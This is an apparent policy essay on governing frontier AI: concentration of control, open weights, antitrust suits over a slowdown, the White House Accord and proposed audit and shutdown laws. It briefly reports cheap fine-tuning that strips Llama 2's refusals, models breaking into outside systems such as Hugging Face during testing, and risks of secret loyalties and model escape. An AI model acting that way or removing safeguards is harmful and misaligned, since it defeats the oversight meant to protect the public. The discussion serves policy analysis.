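The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 moved the programme from the Army to a commission of five civilians, whom the president appointed with the Senate's consent. It also set up the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, with nine members from each chamber, and required the commission to keep the committee "fully and currently informed". This gave Congress a legal right to information that officials had previously shared at their discretion. But the Act left the monopoly in place. The government owned all fissionable material, kept most information about it secret,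 and did not let private companies own reactors until 1954.

A national AI project would be harder to hide than the Manhattan Project, which took about 0.4 per cent of American output in its most expensive year. The combined capital spending that Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta expect in 2026 equals about 2.4 per cent. The government would also have to take over, or work through, companies that already have hundreds of millions of users.

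In another respect, the danger would be greater, because a president with sole control of superintelligence might be able to use it to watch his opponents and replace disloyal officials, which Truman couldn't do with an atomic bomb. The protections of 1946 would then be too weak. Forethought suggests letting many companies adapt the project's models and sell access to them, and forbidding the project to lobby politicians or invest in the media. It concedes that such rules are less reliable than competition. A monopoly may lose nothing by breaking its own rules, since its customers have no rival to turn to.

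The president, Congress and the courts could correct a mistake by a national project only if they learned of it and the people and AI systems in the project still obeyed them.

### An allied or international project

If several governments controlled a project, a president who wanted to misuse it would also have to get past America's partners. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) proposes that the United States and its allies train frontier AI models together with private companies. He thinks this could be safer and more legitimate than leaving the training to technology companies or a single state. He would combine it with national regulation of large training runs, an international agency to monitor that regulation, and an agreement to withhold advanced chips from countries that don't comply.

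The philosopher William MacAskill makes a related proposal in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like*. He thinks most of the benefit would come from giving an international project a monopoly on AGI and from preventing the leading country from becoming a dictatorship. He models the project on Intelsat, which governments set up in 1964 to run communications satellites. He is not confident in every detail, and Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) describes the work as unfinished.

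Members of Intelsat paid for the satellites and voted in proportion to their shares. The American company Comsat began with 61 per cent. On important matters, the votes in favour had to exceed the largest member's own by at least 12.5 percentage points, so Comsat needed partners despite its majority. Permanent rules, which took effect in 1973, tied shares to each member's use of the system and limited any one member to 40 per cent of the votes. Important decisions needed the support of either at least four governors with two-thirds of the votes between them or all but three of the governors. The United States could usually block a decision it disliked but couldn't impose one alone.

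These voting rules would suit an AI project, but much less was at stake with Intelsat. Nobody could use a telephone satellite to overpower the other members. A country that disliked the arrangement could build a rival system without endangering anyone, and in 1971 the Soviet Union and its allies founded one, Intersputnik. If an AI project got far enough ahead, it could become a de facto world government, a possibility that Forethought's *AGI and World Government* examines. Its members would then vote on matters affecting everyone, including countries with no share in it.

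The country that hosts the project could also ignore the votes. British scientists worked on the Manhattan Project, and in 1943 the two governments agreed not to use the bomb against others without each other's consent. Three years later, the Atomic Energy Act stopped the United States from sharing nuclear secrets even with Britain. Most legislators who passed it did not know about the wartime agreement. Britain could not enforce its share in the project, so it built its own bomb and tested it in 1952.

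America's allies have more leverage over AI. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips, and Taiwanese factories produce most of those chips. The allies could withhold future supplies if the United States broke the agreement, but this would not disable chips the project already had. To correct a mistake quickly, they would need part of the project's computing power on their own territory, or a technical system that prevented the host from using the model without them.

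Another difficulty is that Belfield expects his institutions to take years or decades to build. An allied project is therefore a weak answer to anyone who thinks the most dangerous period will be over by 2030.

### A few regulated companies

A few companies are much easier to regulate than thousands, and they can still compete with and criticise one another. Belfield estimates that regulators could focus on the five to ten largest companies in the world. Many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three companies each, whereas each kind of nuclear equipment under export control has six to 59 manufacturers.

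His regulators would first require companies to give notice of large training runs, and might later require approval before a run starts. Auditors could send coded challenges to randomly chosen chips in a data centre. A chip that didn't answer in time might be busy with an undeclared training run. The auditors would learn whether the chip was in use but not what it was computing. A government could deny chips to companies that broke the rules.

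All this depends on frontier training continuing to need enormous amounts of computing power. Belfield says his proposals would be much less compelling if algorithms improved enough to change that. There is some reason to doubt that the need will last, because Kimi K3 came from a company in China, where chips are scarce.

Bostrom (2025), in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, proposes a version of this arrangement in which people and governments around the world could buy shares in the developers. The companies would operate under government safety rules, with stronger corporate governance and protection against expropriation. International agreements could be added where useful and feasible. The proposal's main attraction is that it relies on property law, which courts already enforce. Foreign governments with a stake in the companies might also have less reason to sabotage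 them.

Bostrom calls his model "basically the status quo" and offers it for comparison, without strong conviction. Anthropic's stock market listing has brought the status quo closer to the model, because the public can now buy its shares. But Anthropic's founders still hold just over half the votes on general matters, so most shareholders have a financial interest but little control, and people with no savings have neither. Protection against expropriation is also uncertain in a country whose defence secretary threatened to use the Defense Production Act against Anthropic. And shareholders usually profit from speed, so having more of them does little to stop the companies from racing, which is the main danger of this arrangement.

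Rivals, customers, courts and regulators can correct a company, but in the United States few of them have clear authority to intervene before a disaster. Under the White House accord of September 2026, outside auditors report to a committee of the company's own board. The accord has no formal means of enforcement, according to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026). The Federal Trade Commission is investigating several AI companies for possible unfair or deceptive practices, and a federal task force is considering how existing liability law could apply to them, but investigations and lawsuits usually follow harm.

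### Releasing the weights

Mark Zuckerberg and Jensen Huang would rather make powerful AI widely available than restrict it. According to Axios, Zuckerberg presents "personal superintelligence" for everyone as a safeguard against control by a handful of companies and governments. Huang argues that open models give developers and cybersecurity defenders more tools. Open weights also protect users from decisions by a developer or a government. Export controls took Anthropic's Fable 5 out of service for several weeks, but a hospital that had downloaded an open model could have kept using it. Anyone can also inspect open weights for secret loyalties.

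Releasing a model's weights does not spread power evenly, though. Running a model takes chips, and five companies, including Meta, own most of the world's supply. A company with 100,000 times as many chips as a university can run 100,000 times as many copies of the same free model. Security teams also don't always need public weights. The makers of Firefox used restricted access to a closed model to fix a record number of security bugs, although they needed Anthropic's permission.

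The main reply to Zuckerberg and Huang is Amodei's point that nobody can recall a released model. If a company learns that someone is using its closed model to design a pathogen, it can block that person or withdraw the model. It can do neither once copies of a model are on thousands of private computers.

Users can also remove a model's safeguards. Simon Lermen, Charlie Rogers-Smith and Jeffrey Ladish did this to Meta's Llama 2 in *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B* (2023). With one graphics chip and less than $200, they retrained the model so that it refused only about 1 per cent of harmful requests.

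Leaving dangerous knowledge out of a model works better than training it to refuse. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), Kyle O'Brien, Stephen Casper and colleagues removed text about dangerous biology from the training data of small models. Retraining on up to 300 million tokens of such text did not fully restore the knowledge. But the models could still use dangerous information if someone put it in the prompt, and a stronger model might work out what its developers had left out.

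Being able to recall a model matters more when the damage it could do is hard to repair. Software companies can often patch a flaw within days, but developing and distributing a vaccine may take months. A developer should therefore release weights only after independent testers have removed the safeguards and found that the model still adds little to anyone's ability to cause mass death. If the testers are wrong, nobody can recall the weights, though defenders can try to limit the harm and cloud companies can refuse to run the model.

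### Would a slowdown entrench the leaders?

Slowing AI development could also concentrate power, even if no one intends it. In WKAR's *How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger*, David Bellamy, who works at the UAE-backed Institute of Foundation Models, argues that an industry-wide freeze would let whoever has the strongest model dominate the market. He estimates that the institute's model is about six months behind those of OpenAI and Anthropic. Nick Frosst, a co-founder of the AI company Cohere, says that a privately coordinated slowdown would lock in the advantage of the few laboratories with the most computing power, money and customers.

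Whether they are right depends on what the rule restricts. If every developer had to stop where it was, a six-month gap would last as long as the freeze. If every developer had to work at half speed, Bellamy's institute would need a year to reach the leaders' present level. But if the rule applied only to models stronger than today's best, the institute could get there in six months while the leaders waited. Such a limit would help smaller companies catch up, as long as they could afford to comply. But they would also benefit from rules that bind only their larger competitors, so legislators shouldn't simply accept their account of what is fair.

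Four people who pay for AI subscriptions made a related complaint in court on 18 September 2026, six days after Amodei called for slower development. In *Buist v. Anthropic*, they are suing Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company. They claim that the companies agreed to slow the improvement of their models, in breach of the Sherman Act, which prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Subscribers would then pay the same price for less progress than they would get if the companies competed. The plaintiffs want an injunction and three times their losses. They don't object to a company slowing down on its own, according to Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*.

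Stan (2026) points out in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* that the complaint relies heavily on public statements by the companies' leaders. These may not be enough, because praising a rival's essay is not the same as agreeing to limit one's own products, and no developer has committed to shared limits on the pace of progress. The plaintiffs also allege that company representatives had met regularly since July. Levine (2026) reports in *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Sued Over Alleged AI Slowdown* that the plaintiffs concede any slowdown has not yet affected the products they pay for.

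If the companies did make such an agreement, it might be illegal even if they meant well. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had forbidden its members to bid against each other on price. The society argued that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings. The Court replied that competitors can't defend a restraint by claiming that competition itself is dangerous, because that argument should be made to Congress. Companies may, however, jointly ask Congress for a law that slows all of them.

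Agreements about safety can also reduce safety. In 1969 the Justice Department sued American carmakers, alleging that they had used a joint research arrangement to delay pollution controls. The carmakers settled without admitting wrongdoing.

*Buist* is still at an early stage. Mathur-Ashton (2026) reported on 16 November, in *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action*, that a federal judge had refused to let SpaceXAI, which had invoked arbitration, separate itself from the case. According to Levine, the first case conference is due on 23 December.

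Amodei wanted the government to grant a "narrow waiver" from antitrust law for certain safety conversations. Altman replied that OpenAI did not need to wait for one before starting work, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026). But Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that AI companies approached Congress and regulators about a broad exemption that would cover a coordinated slowdown. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request a ruse. Federal Trade Commission chairman Andrew Ferguson said that regulation combined with an exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging".

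Developers probably don't need an antitrust exemption to warn each other about dangerous behaviour in their models. Jonathan Kanter, a former head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, says the law already allows legitimate cooperation on safety, according to Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*. A 2014 government statement on cybersecurity offers a model for sharing technical information about threats. The statement doesn't settle whether competitors may agree on how fast to develop AI or when to release it. A law that sets limits on speed and release would be better than an exemption that lets the leading companies set them.

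In a second lawsuit, four nonprofits want the opposite of what the subscribers want. In November, they asked a California court to stop OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI from developing or deploying new models, according to Tom's Guide's *A lawsuit could force OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to stop building*. Legislators are better placed to set the pace of AI development than judges, who would have to do it indirectly, using laws that Congress and California wrote for other purposes.

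### Conditions for accepting concentration

Anyone who wants to concentrate control of AI should first show that it is necessary. To prevent theft, the government should try requiring strong security at every company before it creates a single project. To prevent racing, it should first try limits that apply to all developers. To stop people from making pathogens, it should restrict access to the dangerous capability and leave other uses open. Concentration is justified only if these measures would fail and the danger is greater than the risk that a small group would abuse its control.

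A law that concentrates AI development because of China should also expire after two years unless Congress renews it on new evidence, because a project can outlast the reason for starting it. The Manhattan Project began as a race against Germany. In November 1944, American investigators in Strasbourg found papers showing that Germany was nowhere near a bomb. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left the project soon afterwards, but the work went on. An expiry date does not guarantee that the project will end, since Congress repeatedly extended the Patriot Act's power to collect business records before letting it lapse in 2020. The first renewal vote should therefore take place before the project has systems that could help its leaders resist being shut down.

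Control has to be divided while the arrangement lasts. The person who directs the project should not choose its auditors, and the auditors should be able to examine the weights and training data for secret loyalties. Starting a major training run or giving a model a military role should require approval from officials who answer to different institutions. The armed forces should keep at least two independent suppliers, which a single project can't provide. The need for two suppliers is a strong reason to prefer a few companies to one project, unless the danger from several developers is clearly worse.

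Finally, the government needs a practical way to reverse the concentration. It moved the atomic programme from the Army to civilians within five months of passing the 1946 Act, because the Army obeyed and a commission was ready to take over. Breaking up a private monopoly can take much longer. The break-up of the telephone company AT&T took effect in 1984, ten years after the Justice Department sued. A law that concentrates AI should therefore name the successor and require a separate custodian to hold copies of the model weights. It should also pay for another organisation to keep the staff and chips needed to run the models. The government should rehearse the handover early, while it can still complete one without the cooperation of the project's leaders.

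## Designing oversight to fit the justifications offered

A national AI project that expires unless Congress finds new evidence for it can't easily outlast the reason for starting it. Legislators can tie other permissions to their reasons in the same way, whether a developer or a government is asking. They would need to:

1. List the justifications the developer or government relies on, and what each one is supposed to permit.
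2. For each, name a fact that must stay true, in a form that someone could measure.
3. Choose who checks the fact, preferably someone who gains nothing from either answer.
4. Let the checker see whatever could show the fact to be false.
5. Decide what the checker may stop if it is false.
6. Set a date or an event that ends the permission unless someone renews it.

Suppose a developer asks to skip a 30-day safety test because a Chinese company is about to release an equally capable model. The request depends on the claim that a 30-day delay would end America's lead. An intelligence estimate could show that this claim is wrong, so whoever decides must see the estimate. If they agree with the developer, it may skip the test for this model, but skipping it for the next model would require a new decision.

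Developers often offer several justifications together, so when one fails they can fall back on another. Recording what each justification permits prevents this. For example, a developer might be exempted from a test because America's lead is thought to be too short to allow the delay. If the lead turns out to be a year, the developer can't keep the exemption by promising cheaper AI for everyone, because that promise was never accepted as a reason to skip the test.

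Applied to the six main justifications, the steps give these rules:

| Justification | Fact that must stay true | Who checks it | What they may see | What they may stop | When permission lapses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared prosperity | AI gets cheaper and the poorer half's real pay rises | National statistical agencies | Prices, pay, hiring, and use by income and country | Subsidies and tax breaks | After three years without a rise in that pay |
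| Cost of delay | Total risk stays below a legal limit | Independent assessors and public health agencies | Risk estimates, test results and unreleased models | Training, internal use and release | When estimated risk passes the limit |
| National security | Obeying a safety rule would cost America a lead it needs | A cleared committee of Congress | Secret estimates of the lead and reports of theft | The waiver of that rule | After six months |
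| Duty to the nation | The law authorises the work and the military obeys the law | An inspector general with technical staff | Contracts, prompts and risk scores | Uses the law forbids | At the end of each contract |
| Democratic process | A statute authorises the decision | Courts and a public advocate | Test results and the agency's reasons | Approvals without legal authority | When the statute expires |
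| A careful developer | It keeps its safety conditions and takes fewer risks than rivals | Evaluators assigned by a public agency | Code, logs, staff and unfinished models | Training and internal use | When an agreed stopping event occurs |

These rules can conflict. A government may have to choose between keeping a secret and informing voters, between acting quickly and hearing both sides, or between its own control and the interests of people abroad.

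### Secrecy and publicity

In November 2026 Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced the American AI Security Act. The bill would have the National Security Agency examine new models for abilities that could help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological or radiological weapons, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. Gottheimer says outside testers lack the capacity and security clearances to replace government reviewers. He is probably right about the most sensitive tests, but voters can't easily judge an agency that works in secret.

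One compromise is for the agency to publish the conclusions of each review but keep its methods secret. It would say which dangers it tested for, whether the model passed and whether its experts disagreed, but it would not release its test questions or any software flaws. An official with a security clearance from outside the agency would certify that the summary was fair. The public would then know enough to object before a release. But even a conclusion can help an enemy. If the agency announced that a model had failed the test for biological weapons, spies would learn which model to steal.

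The alternative is to keep the whole record secret for a fixed period and let someone with a security clearance argue against the agency during that time. Voters would then learn the reasons too late to influence the decision. America's secret surveillance court is a precedent. It used to hear almost entirely from the government. In 2015, after leaks revealed that it had approved the collection of millions of Americans' phone records, Congress provided for outside lawyers to argue before it and required the government to consider publishing its most important rulings.

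It makes sense to publish conclusions about whether to release a model, because a release affects the public at once. Estimates of China's progress are better published after a delay, because even a summary might expose a source.

### Speed and deliberation

An official who thinks a model is about to cause a disaster may have only hours to act, while a fair hearing can take weeks. In November 2026, experts advising California's governor, Gavin Newsom, proposed letting officials halt a model before a hearing if they had compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk of losing human control, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*. The order would apply while the developer challenged it in court. Officials would have to choose the least restrictive measure that worked and lift it once the danger had passed.

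However, an official could halt a model for bad reasons. Hegseth announced his penalty against Anthropic four days before he signed the formal determination, and a governor could be just as hasty. Even an honest mistake would harm customers who rely on the model.

The larger the possible harm, the less certain officials need to be before they shut down a model. Suppose a two-week shutdown costs a developer and its customers $1 billion. If the model might otherwise cause $2 billion of damage, the shutdown is worthwhile only when the chance of that damage is above 50 per cent. If it might cause $100 billion of damage, any chance above 1 per cent is enough. "Compelling evidence" is therefore a sensible requirement for smaller harms but too strict for the largest ones.

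Legislators can instead deliberate in advance. In *Democracy needs a faster way to control AI*, Kornbluh (2026) argues that Congress should write default rules that take effect automatically if an agency misses a deadline, as Congress did for hazardous waste. A 1984 law barred companies from burying untreated hazardous waste after certain dates, even if the Environmental Protection Agency had not yet set treatment standards. Because delay hurt the industry, companies had a reason to want the agency to finish. However, legislators have to write the default before they know much about the models it will cover, so it may be crude.

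A default can also favour the wrong side. The American AI Security Act would give the NSA 30 days to review a model, extendable by another 30, and let the developer release it if the government missed the deadline. American drug law had a similar default when a company applied to sell thalidomide.

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act has the opposite default: it would pause advanced AI development until a new federal department was fully staffed and had issued safety rules, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*. A president could prolong the pause indefinitely by leaving posts empty. A default that blocks a release needs a limit on how long officials can extend it by inaction, such as a date after which a developer can ask a court to order a decision.

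### National control and people abroad

If the United States keeps the final decision about American models, it could at least agree to pay for the damage they do in other countries. Under a 1972 convention, a country that launches a space object must pay for any damage the object causes on the ground in another country, even if nobody was careless. In 1978, a Soviet satellite with a nuclear reactor scattered debris over northern Canada. Canada claimed about C$6 million, and the Soviet Union eventually paid C$3 million.

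A similar rule for AI would give Congress a financial reason to protect foreigners. But taxpayers would bear the cost unless the government recovered it from developers, and victims of a cyberattack might struggle to prove which model caused it. Compensation also comes after the harm, so it can't justify a risk that everyone will die.

Under another arrangement, each government decides which models may enter its own market. The European Union can already order a developer to withdraw a dangerous model from sale there. This gives Europeans power because developers want European customers. But Europeans would lose the use of the model while its developer continued training it in California, and it could still harm them if it escaped. A country with a small market, such as Kenya, would have little influence alone because a developer could stop selling there. Such countries would have to set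 common conditions and enforce them together.

### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and executives of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers of control:

1. Internal controls monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training and deployment, including its potential to help with cyber, biological and chemical attacks. They should also ensure that it doesn't hack into systems or gain access in unintended ways.
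2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from the internal teams and the auditors, and ensures that the company fixes what they find.

The Accord sets no penalty for signatories that ignore it. Trump called its standards "morally binding" and praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing", according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*. But the Accord allows that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" as the technology evolves, according to The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026).

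CNA (2026) reports that the companies and the administration agreed to a timetable on 3 December. By 31 December 2026, the companies are to form their internal teams, hire external auditors and announce a process for putting the controls in place. By 31 January 2027, they are to have minimum internal standards for the controls, and they "will aim" to have their board committees meet to review compliance.

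Dates give journalists and legislators something definite to ask about. But the auditors may arrive a month before any standards exist, and a board committee could meet on the day its company adopts those standards. The first reviews will probably cover plans more than results.

Trump also announced a Super Intelligence Force on 4 October, led by director of national intelligence Jay Clayton and three other officials. It has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). If the 120 days run from the announcement, the report would be due on 1 February, the day after the Accord's last deadline, and the Force would have almost no time to assess whether the Accord works.

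The Force is also badly placed to oversee the companies. Trump gave it the task of ensuring "that America continues to lead the World in Super Intelligence", and its leaders report to him and his chief of staff. The public therefore has reason to worry that these officials will be too lenient with the industry they promote. One of the Force's leaders is Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who wrote in March that Anthropic could disable Claude during a military operation, which gives Anthropic reason to fear that he will judge it too harshly.

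### How well the Accord supports its signatories' reasons

The Accord fits the careful-developer argument best, because Anthropic and OpenAI need outsiders to confirm that they are careful. But each company hires its own auditor, and none of the four layers requires the company to publish the results. Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with the laboratories, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*.

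The Accord is less suited to the argument that delay does harm. Amodei's hope of curing diseases sooner could justify some risk, but the Accord sets no limit on risk and gives auditors no power to stop a launch. The board committee might be able to stop one, but its members serve a company that profits from launching.

Anthropic and the White House both cite national security as a justification. The Accord covers some of the relevant dangers, since a model that can help make weapons threatens Americans no matter who built it. But its four layers don't mention protecting model weights from theft, and any lead over China depends on that protection.

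When Trump announced the Force, he wrote that by signing the Accord the companies had "confirmed their responsibilities to the American People". This appeals to a duty to the nation, but the Accord gives the American people no way to enforce those responsibilities. It also doesn't address OpenAI's promise of shared prosperity. A safety agreement doesn't have to, but this means OpenAI can't cite the Accord to show that it will share its gains.

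The Accord is least suited to the appeal to democratic process. OpenAI says in its principles that key decisions about AI should not be "just made by AI labs", but under the Accord the labs make all of them. An elected president's signature gives the Accord some standing but cannot make it law.

### The case for leaving it voluntary

The administration's best argument is that voluntary measures can start sooner. If all six companies keep to their dates, they will have outside auditors about three months after signing. Congress is far slower. In *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, Saxena (2026) reported in September that none of the bills had reached the House floor. Their main sponsor, Representative Jay Obernolte, called the process "frustratingly slow".

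The administration also fears that rules would hold back American companies. A December 2025 executive order called for a "minimally burdensome" national framework and linked leadership in AI to economic and national security, according to Mondaq's *President Trump Issues Executive Order On "Ensuring A National Policy Framework"*. A June 2026 order told agencies to set up voluntary government testing of new models for up to 30 days. It expressly ruled out mandatory licensing, MeriTalk reports.

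The administration offers existing law in place of new rules, which might protect big companies from competition. Trump and Federal Trade Commission (FTC) chair Andrew Ferguson both say they will enforce existing law strictly, according to Baker Botts. This could make the Accord stronger than it looks. A company that told customers it followed the Accord when it didn't might be deceiving them, and the FTC can act against deception. But the company would be punished for a false claim about safety, not for a dangerous model, and it could avoid punishment by claiming less.

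A voluntary period helps the government find out which controls work before it writes them into law, but companies have already had one. Crowell & Moring point out that President Biden obtained voluntary safety commitments from many of the same companies in 2023. Three years later, some of their models were breaking into outside systems. This doesn't show that the commitments were useless, since they may have prevented worse incidents. But the government has had three years to learn from them, long enough to make at least incident reports and outside audits compulsory.

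### How self-certification fails

Under the Accord, a company sets its own standards, checks its own models against them and hires the auditor who checks its work. Regulators call it self-certification when a company vouches for its own product. This practice can fail even when everyone involved is honest.

*The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Graham and colleagues, 2026) uses a concept the sociologist Diane Vaughan developed to explain the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. People depart from a safety norm, nothing bad happens, and after enough repetitions they treat the departure as normal. Engineers had seen hot gas erode the shuttle's rubber seals on earlier flights. Each safe return made the erosion seem more acceptable, until people who wanted to delay a launch had to prove that launching was dangerous.

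The space shuttle flew 24 missions safely before Challenger was lost on the 25th, but that record was weaker evidence of safety than it seemed. Even with a 5 per cent chance of disaster on every flight, there would have been about a three in ten chance of completing all 24 safely. A run of AI releases without a catastrophe is weaker evidence still, because each new model can do things that earlier ones couldn't.

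The closest parallel to the Accord is Boeing's 737 MAX. To compete with Airbus, Boeing put larger engines on an old design instead of building a new aircraft, which also spared airlines expensive simulator training. The engines changed how the plane handled, so Boeing added software called MCAS that could push the nose down. Boeing first intended MCAS to act only in rare, steep manoeuvres, but later gave it more power and let it depend on a single sensor, judging each change acceptable.

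The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) was supposed to catch mistakes like this, but Boeing employees did much of the safety analysis on its behalf, and FAA managers overruled agency engineers who objected. Faulty sensor readings set off MCAS on two flights, one in 2018 and one in 2019, and 346 people died.

Barkett and colleagues find similar conditions at AI developers. Competition puts pressure on safety staff, their concerns may not reach the people who decide on a release, and companies enforce their own safety policies. But Barkett and colleagues chose three disasters that investigators had studied thoroughly, so their cases show how this kind of drift happens but not how often it leads to disaster. They also concede that AI developers know more about the dangers than NASA or Boeing did, and that changes to safety policies could be signs of learning.

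They suggest that a company is learning if it changes its rules in response to new information about safety, and drifting if it changes them in response to competitors. By this test, Anthropic's decision in February 2026 to make pausing depend on its lead over competitors looks like drift, while the pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic after their models broke into outside systems look like learning.

Another internal check would do little, since Boeing already had plenty. Barkett and colleagues want evaluators whose funding and access don't depend on the developer, and an investigator like the National Transportation Safety Board, which examines accidents independently and publishes its findings. They would also require evidence that a model is safe before it advances to wider use, instead of letting it proceed until someone proves it is dangerous.

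Hassabis's industry-funded standards body would be a partial remedy because it would move testing outside the company. American stockbrokers also pay for the body that supervises them, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority. A public agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, must approve the authority's rules, and brokerage firms that deal with the public generally have to join. Hassabis's body would need both safeguards.

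Even with those safeguards, tests in the 30 days before release would come too late for dangers from internal models, such as the one that broke into Hugging Face.

### What binding rules add

Unlike the Accord, the EU AI Act gives a public body, the European Commission, powers over developers. The Act presumes that a model carries systemic risk if training it took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. The developer must assess and reduce that risk and report serious incidents. The Commission can demand documents, test the model, and order the developer to restrict or withdraw it. Since August 2026 it has also been able to fine developers up to 3 per cent of their worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Act applies to Meta even though the company refused to sign the EU's voluntary code of practice in 2025.

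American states have not gone as far. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report incidents. The state has since passed SB 813, which sets up a system of independent verification organisations, and AB 1405, which creates a public register of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). Newsom's experts propose that the state set the safety standards, which companies now write for themselves. They also propose that it license auditors and consider assigning them to companies, CalMatters reports. The legislature has not yet acted on these proposals.

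Illinois was the first state to require outside audits. Its SB 315 will make developers undergo one every year from 2028, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Who Determines the Rules, Who Pays for the Infrastructure?* (2026). If a developer released a model every three months, customers could be using four new ones before the next audit.

Congress had passed none of its main AI safety bills by early December 2026. Obernolte and Representative Lori Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act in July. It would license competing outside verifiers and let the government revoke a licence if a verifier's work proved unreliable, according to Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that promotes this approach. A verifier that went easy on a developer would risk its business. The SAFE AI Act, which three representatives outlined in November, would have the government assign testers to check models before release or broad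 internal use, according to Kornbluh. Assigning testers deals more directly with the problem of developers choosing their own auditors.

A plan that Kornbluh attributes to Senator Mark Kelly would use public employees instead. Its terms match those of *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), which would give agencies six months to define hazard levels, as they do for nuclear sites and dangerous germs. Federal examiners would then work inside the leading companies and check whether each model's safeguards fit its hazard level. A developer couldn't replace an examiner who criticized it, but the government would have to recruit people who could earn far more from the companies they examined.

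### When officials could stop a model

The proposals differ most over how much danger officials must show before they step in. Under the FRONTIER Act, the commerce secretary could suspend a model's development, internal use or deployment only if it "presents an imminent catastrophic risk", according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). Fathom supports the bill but wants the government to be able to make companies fix gaps in their safeguards much earlier. In November Trahan outlined a revision that would let officials order such fixes.

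Anthropic's own draft bill would require more. The Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal judge that a model could foreseeably, and soon, cause damage above $1 billion or leave more than 50 people dead or badly hurt. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). No reported incident has done that much harm. Requiring a judge's agreement would protect developers from arbitrary officials, which Anthropic has good reason to want. But the bill seems to give the government less power than Amodei has publicly called for, which would let it block any model that failed its tests.

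Several rules also have gaps for models that developers use only internally. The EU AI Act mostly exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market. The AI Kill Switch Act would let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown, but it covers only systems that companies offer to others and excludes incidents during structured testing. Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the bill two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) notes that the break-in began during a test of an unreleased model, so the bill might not have covered it.

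Only fines as large as the EU's are likely to change a decision about a major release. At about $10 billion a quarter, OpenAI's revenue matches California's maximum penalty of $1 million per violation in about 13 minutes. The Kill Switch Act would charge up to $20 million a day for defying an emergency order, nearly a fifth of OpenAI's daily revenue. The EU's fine of 3 per cent of annual revenue would come to about $1.2 billion if OpenAI's revenue held at that rate for a year.

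Few of these proposals put a time limit on a developer's permission to operate. The National AI Charter Act, a framework from Representative Pramila Jayapal, is an exception. It would require AI companies to get a federal charter and renew it every ten years. Companies worth $1 billion or more would also need Congress's approval. Ten years is far too long to wait before checking whether a developer still deserves its charter. Shorter charters would help, as long as an agency could renew routine ones without a vote in Congress.

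### Starting from the Accord

Supporters of national rules disagree about what should happen to state laws. As introduced, the FRONTIER Act would stop states from adding their own duties on auditing, risk disclosure and incident reporting. Matt Schruers, who heads a technology trade association, says differing state rules are especially costly for small businesses. Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah, objects to the three-year ban on state rules that some in Congress want, calling three years "a lifetime in AI". Keith (2026) reports both views in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*.

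The SAFE AI Act would instead set "a floor – not a ceiling", according to the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). A floor is the better choice while federal rules are untested. Schruers's worry about small businesses is also a weak objection to laws like California's SB 53, whose main duties apply only to developers with over $500 million in annual revenue.

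Any federal regulator will need more money. The government's AI testing centre has about $10 million a year, Kornbluh writes, while the Food and Drug Administration spends $2.1 billion a year overseeing drugs. A draft bill that Obernolte and Trahan released in June would have given the centre $300 million over three years, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). That works out to $100 million a year, ten times the centre's present budget but less than 5 per cent of what the drug regulator spends.

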